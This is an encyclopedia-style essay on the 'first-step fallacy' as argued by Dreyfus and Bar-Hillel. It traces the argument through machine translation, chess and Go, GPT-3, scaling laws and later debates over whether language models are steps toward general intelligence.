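# The first-step fallacy: climbing a tree to reach the moon

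## What the first-step fallacy is and where it comes from

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of inferring from an early success at a task that the same line of work will lead to general intelligence. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) of it from the 1960s into the 2010s. He credited the name to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who had worked on machine translation and been disappointed by it. Dreyfus himself compared the mistake to climbing a tree and reporting progress toward the moon.

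Narrow intelligence is skill at one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess. General intelligence is the ability to handle the range of tasks that people can handle, including new ones. In a machine it is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and definitions differ over how wide the range has to be. A symbolic program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, and most AI programs were of this kind when Dreyfus began to write about the field. A neural network consists of simple numerical units, loosely modelled on brain cells, whose connections change as the network processes examples. A language model is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions, reason and act.

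### The man in the tree

In 1963 the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman published *Computers and Thought*, an anthology of the most important recent AI papers. They held that the field was making tangible progress and defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus (1965) replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree also made progress toward a moon flight.

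The climber is right that he is some metres nearer to the moon, at least when it is overhead. But he has chosen the wrong measure of progress, because getting to the moon does not depend on how high he climbs. Dreyfus's example from the anthology was a program that answered questions about baseball, provided the user kept to a drastically restricted vocabulary and grammar. The anthology described it as an "important initial step" toward discovering what goes on when someone comprehends something. It was such a step only if understanding ordinary English is more of what the program already did, and giving the program a larger vocabulary would not have shown whether that was true.

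Dreyfus thought he saw the same pattern throughout the field, a dramatic early success followed by diminishing returns. Researchers might be moving along a continuum like velocity, where each gain becomes harder as one approaches the speed of light. Or they might face a discontinuity, like someone who climbs a tree to reach the moon and runs out of tree. In *What Computers Can't Do*, a book that reused much of the RAND paper, Dreyfus (1972) explained that a continuum calls for greater effort, while a discontinuity calls for "entirely different techniques."

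Both readings predict diminishing returns, so Dreyfus needed a separate reason to believe in the discontinuity. He looked for it in transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. He argued that people rely on a marginal awareness of the whole situation, a sense of what is essential in it, and a tolerance for ambiguity, and that step-by-step programs lacked all three. He thought that tasks differ in kind according to whether they require these abilities, and that the early successes had come from tasks that do not. This claim about human psychology and programs could be false even if his point about climbing trees is right.

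The alchemy of the title is a second comparison that makes the same point. Alchemists had a real early success, distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and after several hundred years of failing to turn lead into gold they still would not believe that chemical methods cannot transmute metals. Feigenbaum and Feldman had conceded that existing programs were at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, urged their colleagues to keep working toward human intelligence, and added that nobody had produced any evidence, argument or theorem to show an insurmountable hurdle on the way. In a footnote, Dreyfus rewrote their passage for an alchemist, replacing programs with base metals and human intelligence with the philosopher's stone, and had to change very little else. An alchemist could have said it all in good faith, which suggests that knowing of no obstacle is weak evidence that none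 exists when one does not yet understand the problem.

In that passage, Feigenbaum and Feldman assume a continuum and invite the critic to disprove it. They do not, strictly speaking, infer anything from an early success, but such a success makes the assumption feel safe. Dreyfus seems to have seen it this way too, since he described the researchers as "blinded by their early success" and hypnotised by the idea that thinking is a continuum.

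### Bar-Hillel's talk and Dreyfus's correction

In his 1972 book, Dreyfus refers to a phenomenon that Bar-Hillel "has called the 'fallacy of the successful first step'". His endnote gives an example from Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* but cites nothing by Bar-Hillel, so the attribution there rests on Dreyfus's word. It has some support elsewhere. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), Bar-Hillel wrote and spoke about "the fallacy of the first step", and at a cybernetics symposium in October 1967 he illustrated it with a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well. He said one cannot deduce from this that it will play the rest well.

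Dreyfus quotes a talk Bar-Hillel gave to SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI. The endnote cites Bar-Hillel's "Critique of June 1966 Meeting" in the group's newsletter. Bar-Hillel complained that people who get a computer to do something for the first time then treat the remaining steps as an exercise in technical ability. He said the step from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little "is very much smaller than the next step", which is doing it well.

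Dreyfus used the quotation against Marvin Minsky of MIT, who in 1968 had published a collection of programs by his students. Minsky admitted that the programs had narrow applications but denied that this showed a lack of progress toward generality, and he called them "steps toward ways to handle knowledge". Narrow results don't prove a lack of progress, but the claim that the programs were steps needs support, and Dreyfus examined them to see whether they provided it. The most praised was Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, which solved algebra problems stated in words and of which Minsky said that "it understands English". STUDENT cut sentences into pieces at words such as "times" and "equals" and tried to turn the pieces into equations it could solve. Because it always treated "times" as multiplication, it would take the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies" for a product of two quantities.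 Ambiguity stayed under control because everything had to come out as soluble algebra, a requirement missing from ordinary conversation, to which people would have wanted to extend the program.

This is why Dreyfus, right after quoting Bar-Hillel, called him "too generous". Bar-Hillel had treated the fallacy as overestimating how easy the remaining steps would be. Dreyfus replied that claiming even an easy first step requires a reason to believe that further steps of that sort could eventually reach the goal. He found no such reason in Minsky's collection, and wrote that its steps "may well be strides in the opposite direction".

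### The two objections as arguments

Writers on AI often run these two complaints together under the one name. They are different arguments, and different evidence bears on them. Call Bar-Hillel's the *distance objection*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine now does some task, but does it badly.
2. Getting a machine from not doing a task to doing it badly is a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing it well.
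3. Therefore, the present success gives little reason to expect that a machine will soon do the task well.

The argument depends on premise 2, a generalisation about how technology develops. Bar-Hillel based it on experience, without measurements. A task would count against it if machines went from poor to expert performance faster, or with less work, than they had gone from nothing to poor. One such task might be an exception, but many would make the premise false. The objection is also compatible with eventual success, because a long second step can still reach its goal.

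Dreyfus's version is the *direction objection*:

1. An early success is a step toward general intelligence only if more work of the same kind could eventually get there.
2. The success does not by itself show that more work of the same kind could get there.
3. Therefore, the success does not by itself show that anyone has taken a step toward general intelligence.

In this form the argument is hard to reject, but it is also rather modest, because it only puts the burden of proof on whoever claims to have taken a first step. Dreyfus wanted to make the stronger claim that more work of the same kind would *not* reach the goal, which is also more likely to be wrong. To support it, he had to add his claim about the human abilities that programs lacked.

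Premise 1 is also open to some doubt. Work can contribute to a goal that more of the same work would never reach, as when chemists inherited the alchemists' methods of distillation. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, made a related point in a 1968 rebuttal that Stager and Martinez quote in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* He complained that Dreyfus judged each piece of AI research by whether it had itself produced intelligence, which is like judging workers in aerodynamics by whether they can fly. This is a strong objection to anyone who calls early work worthless, but a weaker one to Dreyfus, who concluded in the RAND paper that the money and effort had not been wasted if researchers would learn from the difficulties. He objected to counting the results as progress toward intelligence.

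Transfer, the carrying over of ability or method from one task to another, would count against the direction objection. If a method that engineers developed for one task goes on to handle many different tasks, without a fresh design for each, there is at least some reason to think that pursuing it further leads toward general ability. Further success at the original task, however impressive, gives no such reason. The same evidence can therefore count against one objection but not the other. A program that goes from feeble to unbeatable at a single game within a few years weakens the distance objection but not the direction objection. The reverse is true of a system that does hundreds of unrelated things, all of them poorly.

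The words "of the same kind" need to be defined in advance. If a defender of Dreyfus could wait until some method succeeded and then declare it a new kind of work, no evidence could count against the objection. Dreyfus was fairly clear that his main target was digital computers following explicit rules, but he was more guarded about neural networks. He called enthusiasm for the perceptron, an early network, "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy", citing Minsky and Papert's finding that such machines did well on very simple problems but rapidly got worse on harder ones. Yet in another endnote, he conceded that a sufficiently complex neural net might, in theory, be able to learn. These positions are consistent, because an approach may turn out to work even though its early results were no evidence that it would.

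### The monkey, and a stronger claim

Dreyfus returned to the subject in a 2012 paper on the history of first-step fallacies. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes his definition of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum with AI at its end, and that every improvement to a program is therefore progress, "no matter how trivial". Dreyfus named common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely need to state, as the obstacle that the believers had not expected. His 1965 paper had used the image of a man in a tree, and in 2012 he quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon".

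Masís (2015), in *The Primacy of Phenomenology Over Cognitivism*, lists the episodes that Dreyfus's 2012 paper covers, starting with early simulations of human problem-solving, followed by attempts to store everyday facts in huge databases, programs that encoded the rules of human experts, a humanoid robot named Cog, and finally the "singularity", a predicted runaway growth of machine intelligence. On the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that if there is machine intelligence greater than human, there will be superintelligence soon after. Dreyfus called that premise an explicit example of the first-step fallacy, and added that Chalmers needed a successful AI program as a step before his first one. The second criticism is better, because Chalmers's premise starts from a machine that already surpasses people, which is hardly an early success at a limited task.

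The 2012 paper also makes a stronger claim than the older texts. As Masís quotes it, there is "no reason to think that we are making progress towards AI", or even that AI is possible, and if it is impossible then talk of incremental progress makes no sense. In 1965 Dreyfus had said only that real advances in the hard areas would need a quite different kind of computer, and that the one "existing prototype" for it was the human brain, which nobody understood well. But the existence of a prototype is some reason to think such a computer is possible, and it is not clear why this no longer counted as a reason in 2012. The first-step fallacy can't explain the change, because exposing it only refutes the argument for optimism based on early success.

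### A bad inference and a true conclusion

A bad inference can have a true conclusion. If the man in the tree had concluded from his climb that people would one day reach the moon, he would have been right, but for a terrible reason. Showing that a researcher has committed the first-step fallacy therefore discredits the researcher's reasoning, but leaves open whether general intelligence is near, far off or out of reach. Papert thought that Dreyfus repeatedly went from criticizing researchers' reasoning to claiming that their goals were impossible. He used the term "Unthinkable Fallacy" for declaring a procedure impossible merely because one cannot think how to carry it out. Stager and Martinez list chess, translation and face recognition among the tasks that looked impossible for this reason but turned out to be possible.

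Dreyfus had himself supplied the other limit on the last page of the RAND paper's argument. Three hundred years later, he wrote, we did get gold from lead, "and we have touched the moon", though in December 1965 only uncrewed probes had done so. Success came after people gave up working at the level of alchemy and reached that of chemistry, or the deeper level of the nucleus. He advised the climber to come down and perhaps discover fire and the wheel. On this account the goal was attainable all along but the route was wrong, so building a generally intelligent machine would not be enough to refute the direction objection. One would also have to know whether the work that produced the machine continued the work Dreyfus was criticising or replaced it.

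## Two early cases: machine translation and chess

Dreyfus's remark about climbing trees only warns against an inference, so nobody can test it by itself. But in the same 1965 paper, he sorted intelligent activities into a table of four areas and judged how far digital computers could get in each. He meant the table to explain the successes so far and predict where more would come.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
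|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| II. Non-formal | Meaning depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles, translating a natural language | "Totally intractable" |
| III. Simple formal | Exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Tic-tac-toe, checkers | Good |
| IV. Complex formal | Exact rules, but too many possibilities to work through | Chess, Go | Open "to only a small extent" |

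On this view, researchers had succeeded in Areas I and III and wrongly expected to succeed in II and IV too. Dreyfus's example was Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs. They said their program for proving theorems in logic would help them learn how to solve difficult problems such as playing chess and understanding English prose. Dreyfus put these two tasks in different areas of his table.

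The table's claim is stronger than the direction objection. Dreyfus held that machines able to handle Area II "could not be digital computers", whatever program they ran. He looked instead to a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that translation and pattern recognition might require a new type of computer. It would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities, and its individual components would not have simple, easily described functions.

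### The box was in the pen

According to Dreyfus, machine translation had the earliest success and the "most unequivocal failure". The success was a mechanical dictionary, built in 1954, that translated word by word. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research, and by Dreyfus's account they mainly learned more about how complicated syntax and meaning are.

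He took much of this story from Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. Bar-Hillel estimated that when the first conference on machine translation met in June 1952, the equivalent of about three people worldwide were working on it full-time, at a cost of some ten thousand dollars a year. By 1958 there were 200 to 250 people and the cost was three million dollars. Researchers came to feel that a working system was close, because many problems had been solved quickly and an expert reader could often make good sense of the output. Bar-Hillel thought this was an illusion. They had solved many problems, but these were "just the simplest ones", and the gap between their output and an experienced translator's work was still enormous.

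Bar-Hillel (1960) makes his main argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy named John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" has only two senses, a writing tool and an enclosure for small children. Every reader immediately picks the enclosure, but he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

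Grammar cannot settle which sense of "pen" is meant, since both are nouns and fit the sentence equally well. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start the field, had proposed looking at enough words on either side of the ambiguous one. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, because they use knowledge that is not in the passage, in this case that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen but fits easily in a playpen. He also gave a pair of sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that interprets "pen" as the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby gets the first right and the second wrong.

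Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why they could not simply give the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because what people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel granted that one could imagine a machine making the same inferences, but said there was no serious proposal for how. This concession undermines his conclusion. The lack of a proposal in 1960 was a reason not to expect a solution soon, but it did not show that no "imaginable" program could solve the problem.

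Bar-Hillel had a better argument about quantities. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have a few tens of thousands of possible combinations of English renderings. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible renderings, then 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations are left. The program has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the combinations, but not necessarily 99 per cent of the work, because the four remaining words may all be as hard to resolve as "pen". Bar-Hillel counted this as a case of the "80% fallacy". The last 20 per cent takes many times the effort of the first 80, he wrote, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". His claim about effort is the distance objection, but he goes well beyond it in claiming that the last few per cent can never be done.

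Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself among a growing minority who were quite certain that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". But he also wrote, in less absolute terms, that some saw the field as being at an impasse from which it was unlikely to emerge without a radical change in the whole approach.

### How machines came to translate well

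Machine translation changed radically when engineers stopped writing rules and trained neural networks on large collections of translated text. For some time, Bar-Hillel's sentence remained about as hard as before. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2020) tested neural translation from Chinese into English on 1,200 examples that require common sense. In one, a Chinese word can mean either an attack or research on a hard problem, but only an attack makes sense as something an army launches on an enemy's building. The systems preferred the right translation at most 60.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. The paper also tested early language models, which saw only the two English sentences and had to choose the more plausible one. The best was right 71 per cent of the time, which suggests that a network could learn some of the missing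 knowledge just by predicting text.

Later results on the same examples are hard to compare. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how closely translations by two newer language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, match a reference translation, not the percentage of correct answers. A better translation can get a lower score because its wording differs from the reference.

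Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to Bar-Hillel's problem in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. They gave language models English words in context, each with a list of its dictionary senses, and the best model chose correctly 95.6 per cent of the time. On older versions of the test, specialised systems had stayed between 79 and 83 per cent for years, about what one would expect from the 80% fallacy. Part of the rise comes from corrections to the answer key. Three lexicographers reviewed the most disputed of the test's 4,917 items, changed 211 answers and removed 56 items. Supplying the senses also makes the task easier, but Bar-Hillel had supplied his two senses as well. The lexicographers often disagreed on the hard items. The best models did slightly worse than the lexicographers at the finest distinctions of meaning and about equally well at coarser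 ones.

For whole translations, Bar-Hillel's standard was the qualified human translator. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed the results of an annual translation competition in which annotators mark the errors in the machine translations and in a human one. In 2022 and 2023 the human translation came first for five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first for none of three, and for English to Spanish it was eighth of fifteen. Depending on the language pair, between 19 and 87 per cent of the segments in the human translations contained at least one error, so a person could have produced better ones. But Bar-Hillel had said that he was comparing averages, and that ordinary translators make mistakes too.

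Machines still fail on some sentences like his. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine Czech word for "nurses", although the holders of a men's record are men. The collection now has 3,456 items in 109 languages. Contributors could submit only sentences that at least eight of ten systems got wrong, so the collection proves that such sentences exist but doesn't show how common they are.

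The history of translation supports the distance objection. It took a few years to produce rough output that an expert could use, and about seventy more to overtake the human translations in the competition. The history also refutes the claims of impossibility that Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus added, since digital computers eventually managed the "totally intractable" task. Bar-Hillel was right that the surrounding words are not enough, but he assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia. Nobody had to, because a network can learn the relative sizes of boxes and pens from text written by people who knew them.

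Dreyfus does better on the question of route, since nobody achieved good translation by enlarging the mechanical dictionary. The networks that succeeded even resemble the machine Shannon described, in that few of their components have a function that is easy to state, although they run on ordinary digital computers. Later translation research is harder to reconcile with the objection about direction. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, a network design they tested mainly on translation, which became the basis of nearly all the large language models that followed. Work on one narrow task had led well beyond it, though probably nobody could have given Dreyfus a good reason to expect this in advance.

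### Chess and the boundary that moved

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. In the same talk he predicted that within ten years computers would also prove an important mathematical theorem and write music that critics would value. The year before, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that, judging from their experience with logic and chess, "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power still missing. This is a very clear case of the first-step fallacy. In October 1960 their own chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Five years later, two years before Simon's deadline, Dreyfus noted that no program could play even amateur chess.

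The number of possible continuations in chess grows exponentially, but a good player considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving. Dreyfus thought that a marginal awareness of the whole board draws the player's attention to the part that matters before the player starts "counting out" moves one by one. A program can only count out moves, so it must either search far too much or follow rules for ignoring moves, and such rules will sometimes discard the best one. Dreyfus expected attempts to refine the rules to become circular, because whether a piece is in danger depends on such things as who has the initiative and whether checkmate threatens, and these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger.

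Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, reported that Dreyfus had since lost badly to a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, in a game Papert had arranged. When a newsletter printed the moves above Dreyfus's line about amateur chess, Dreyfus protested that the line had been a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction. He was right, but Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development. If it did not, because it was no champion and did not think like a person, then Dreyfus had no disagreement with researchers who hoped only for ordinary human competence. If it did, then his way of locating the boundary had failed on the example he discussed most, and there was little reason to trust it on the others.

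In a section called "Success and Subsequent Stagnation", Papert argued that the theory of separate areas rested on the claim that research had stalled, which an outsider cannot judge just by looking. Dreyfus had made fun of a robot arm that needed minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and that they had cut the time to a tenth while Dreyfus's article was in press. The early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. Dreyfus had read mostly the earliest papers, which explained why he saw early success and no later progress.

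Papert also complained that Dreyfus never did the arithmetic. A typical position offers about 7 legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess, so looking *n* moves ahead means examining roughly 7ⁿ or 30ⁿ sequences. For six moves, that is about 118,000 in checkers and 729 million in chess. But checkers also passes 729 million at eleven moves, and a faster computer can search further ahead in both games. Dreyfus had written that this difference of degree "turns out in practice to be a difference in kind". Papert wanted to know what would happen on a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity.

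In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined up to 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its makers had largely tuned by hand. Simon's prediction was off by thirty years, but Dreyfus was wrong too, about the kind of machine he mainly had in mind. Deep Blue had no marginal awareness of the board, and the circle he feared did no harm, because a machine that can search far enough ahead needs only a fairly crude definition of danger.

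Go was harder because a typical position has around 250 legal moves and there is no simple way to score a position. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. One of its neural networks proposed promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search explored where the proposed moves led. In his table Dreyfus had written that chess and Go call for "global intuition and detailed counting out", which is a fairly good description of AlphaGo. He seems to have understood what Go requires but wrongly thought that a digital computer could not provide it.

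Both games support the distance objection, if one measures distance in years of research. Researchers took only a few years to write chess programs that played badly, and about forty more to write one that beat the champion. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, came after sixty years of work on games, though its own training was fast. In 2017 it went from random moves to overtaking Stockfish, the leading chess program, in four hours on thousands of specialised processors. This shows that once researchers have the right method, a machine may go from feeble to unbeatable within hours.

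### What the games were good for

None of this shows whether mastery of chess or Go helped with anything else. Deep Blue's mastery of chess apparently helped very little. Its chips and scoring rules were for chess alone, and IBM retired the machine after the match. Dreyfus's climber is a fair comparison here, since the programmers had reached the top of the tree and more of the same work would only have produced better chess.

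AlphaGo was different because later systems built on its method. It had learned partly from records of human games and partly by playing against itself. AlphaZero learned by self-play alone, and DeepMind used the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, supplying only the rules of each. Every game still needed its own trained network, and the one for chess could not play Go, so only the method transferred. The next system, MuZero, was not given the rules and learned 57 Atari video games as well. In 2022 AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways of multiplying matrices as a game. Two years later AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's method with a language model and solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

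This is real transfer, and it weakens the direction objection somewhat. Self-play goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which improved by having copies of itself play each other. Dreyfus had placed checkers in Area III and warned against expecting its techniques to work in Area IV. But unlike ordinary conversation, every task on the list, from Go to the Olympiad, has an exact test of success, such as a win, a score or a proof that a computer can check.

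Language models have since adopted AlphaGo's learning by reward more readily than its search. Engineers now train them on problems with checkable answers and reward the attempts that succeed, which is something like self-play without an opponent. When DeepSeek's engineers built R1, they tried a tree search like AlphaGo's and gave it up, partly because text offers far more possible continuations than a board does. Learning by reward is older than AlphaGo, so its use in language models can't be credited entirely to AlphaGo. A language model also gets most of its range from predicting text before this training begins, and it is hard to see how more work on Go would have supplied that.

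## GPT-3 as a first step: Mitchell's charge and the replies

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could answer trivia questions, translate sentences and write passable essays. A year later, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell used it as one of three examples of the first-step fallacy. The others were Deep Blue, which admirers had hailed as the first step of an AI revolution, and Watson, an IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". For GPT-3, Mitchell quotes the phrase "step toward general intelligence", but her endnote dates its source to 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

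Mitchell then quotes Dreyfus's definition and his brother's comparison to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon, and names common sense as the obstacle. Her whole discussion of the fallacy takes fewer than 250 words. The other three fallacies she describes are assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, naming programs and tests after the human abilities we hope they have, and thinking that intelligence is all in the brain.

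Most of Mitchell's support for the first fallacy appears elsewhere in her paper. Neural networks often learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that give the right answer in the training examples for the wrong reason, and then fail in unfamiliar situations. Common sense, as she describes it, includes an infant's grasp of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to abstract and draw analogies. She wrote that nobody yet knew how to give machines these abilities, but also that researchers were still debating whether more network layers and more data would produce understanding, or whether "something more fundamental is missing". If that was an open question in 2021, she had shown only that GPT-3 might not be a step toward general intelligence, which is the modest form of the direction objection.

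### The cars promised for 2020

Mitchell's paper opens with predictions about driverless cars. In 2015 *The Guardian* ran a headline saying that readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. A year later *Business Insider* expected ten million self-driving cars by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million within a year. None of these predictions came true. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix.

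By November 2026 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week, and by its own analyses, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. But on 11 November California barred its cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

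This history supports the distance objection. Engineers had cars driving themselves in good conditions many years before they had a large commercial service, and rare situations still cause trouble. It supports the direction objection much less, because more work on driving did eventually produce self-driving cars. The failed forecasts were about driving, so they can't show whether success at one task leads to general intelligence.

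### Learning from a few examples

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied to Mitchell in 2021. He found the first fallacy she described hard to evaluate because she discussed it only briefly. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning.

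In few-shot learning, the user puts a few examples of a task into the text the model has to continue. Given the text "big: small, hot: cold, early:", a good language model will continue with "late". Nobody has told it that the task is to give opposites, and its parameters do not change. If the text contains three English sentences with their French translations and then a fourth English sentence, the same model will translate the fourth into French. Earlier systems usually needed a separate round of training for each task, often with thousands of examples.

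This is transfer, and it counts against the direction objection in a way that Deep Blue's victory did not, because OpenAI's engineers had not designed GPT-3 to give opposites or to translate. But its arithmetic got worse as the numbers got longer. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80 per cent of three-digit ones, but only about 9 per cent of five-digit ones. Dreyfus had cited the same pattern against the perceptron. Mitchell could also have answered that the training text is full of opposites, translations and sums, so the examples may have cued tasks GPT-3 had already learned more than they taught it new ones. Even so, one network had learned many tasks from a single kind of training, which is at least some reason to pursue the method further.

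In another reply, the 2021 blog post *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, the reviewer guesses that chess-like tasks are one in 100,000 of those a general intelligence should handle, which puts chess at 0.001 per cent of general intelligence. The reviewer's guess for GPT-3 is 1 per cent. In orders of magnitude, GPT-3 is then closer to general intelligence, a factor of 100 away, than to chess, a factor of 1,000 away. But the calculation assumes that chess, GPT-3 and general intelligence belong on one scale, which Mitchell disputes. The reviewer does grant that the fallacy is real, and that researchers tend to fit their methods to particular tasks and then mistake the results for something broader.

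### A curve in place of a hunch

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon had nothing but their experience to support the "moderate extrapolation" they proposed. Builders of language models can point to scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of many training runs. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

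L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A, B, a and b are constants chosen to make the curve fit. Hoffmann and colleagues gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data from a published graph and found that these values fitted it poorly. Their own estimates were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

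With the corrected values, a model of GPT-3's size, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, should have a loss of about 1.82 + 0.06 + 0.13 = 2.01. Hoffmann and colleagues also built Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 if the terms are added before rounding. The smaller model should predict text better, because GPT-3 had too little text for its size. The curve also has diminishing returns. Halving the parameter term takes about seven times the parameters, and halving the data term takes nearly seven times the text.

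A fitted curve is much better evidence than a hunch, but it is evidence about loss. A model with a loss of 2.01 is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 7.5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.97 reduces that number to 7.2. The difference is small, but on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 had scored 43.9 per cent and Chinchilla scored 67.6. The two models' training texts differed in quality as well as length, so the formula does not account for the whole gap. Still, we cannot use the formula to predict that lowering loss by 0.04 would add over twenty points on an exam, let alone to determine which value of L would amount to general intelligence.

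OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), made the case for treating loss as more than this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code, which is a different scale from Hoffmann's. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. So better prediction and greater ability have gone together over the long run. But the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would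 appear at which loss.

Over shorter periods, lower loss has not always meant greater ability. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that uses rewards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists some of his figures. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but scores lower on the index, at 137 against 149.

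### The Dreyfus brothers on neural networks

Defenders of language models can also answer that Dreyfus was attacking something else, since nobody wrote GPT-3's knowledge into it as rules. Dreyfus's own later work gives this some support. In 1972 he had cited Minsky and Papert's finding against the perceptron, but in 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that Minsky and Papert had analysed only networks with one layer, and that their book "suggests much more than it actually demonstrates". In the Dreyfuses' view, no one had ever really refuted the research programme started by Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron. Symbolic AI seemed to be failing because it assumed that every domain has a theory one can write down, which neural networks did not need to assume.

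The perceptron is an awkward example of the first-step fallacy because it is an ancestor of the systems that now come closest to general intelligence. Rosenblatt's early results may still have been poor evidence for his approach, even though the approach was right, or at least led to a lot of progress.

Still, the brothers did not think neural networks were bound to succeed. Networks might simply be "getting a deserved chance to fail", as symbolic AI had. When critics said that networks were bad at solving problems step by step, network researchers were confident they would fix this in time, and the brothers were reminded of the symbolic researchers of the 1960s. (The network researchers were right, although it took them more than thirty years.)

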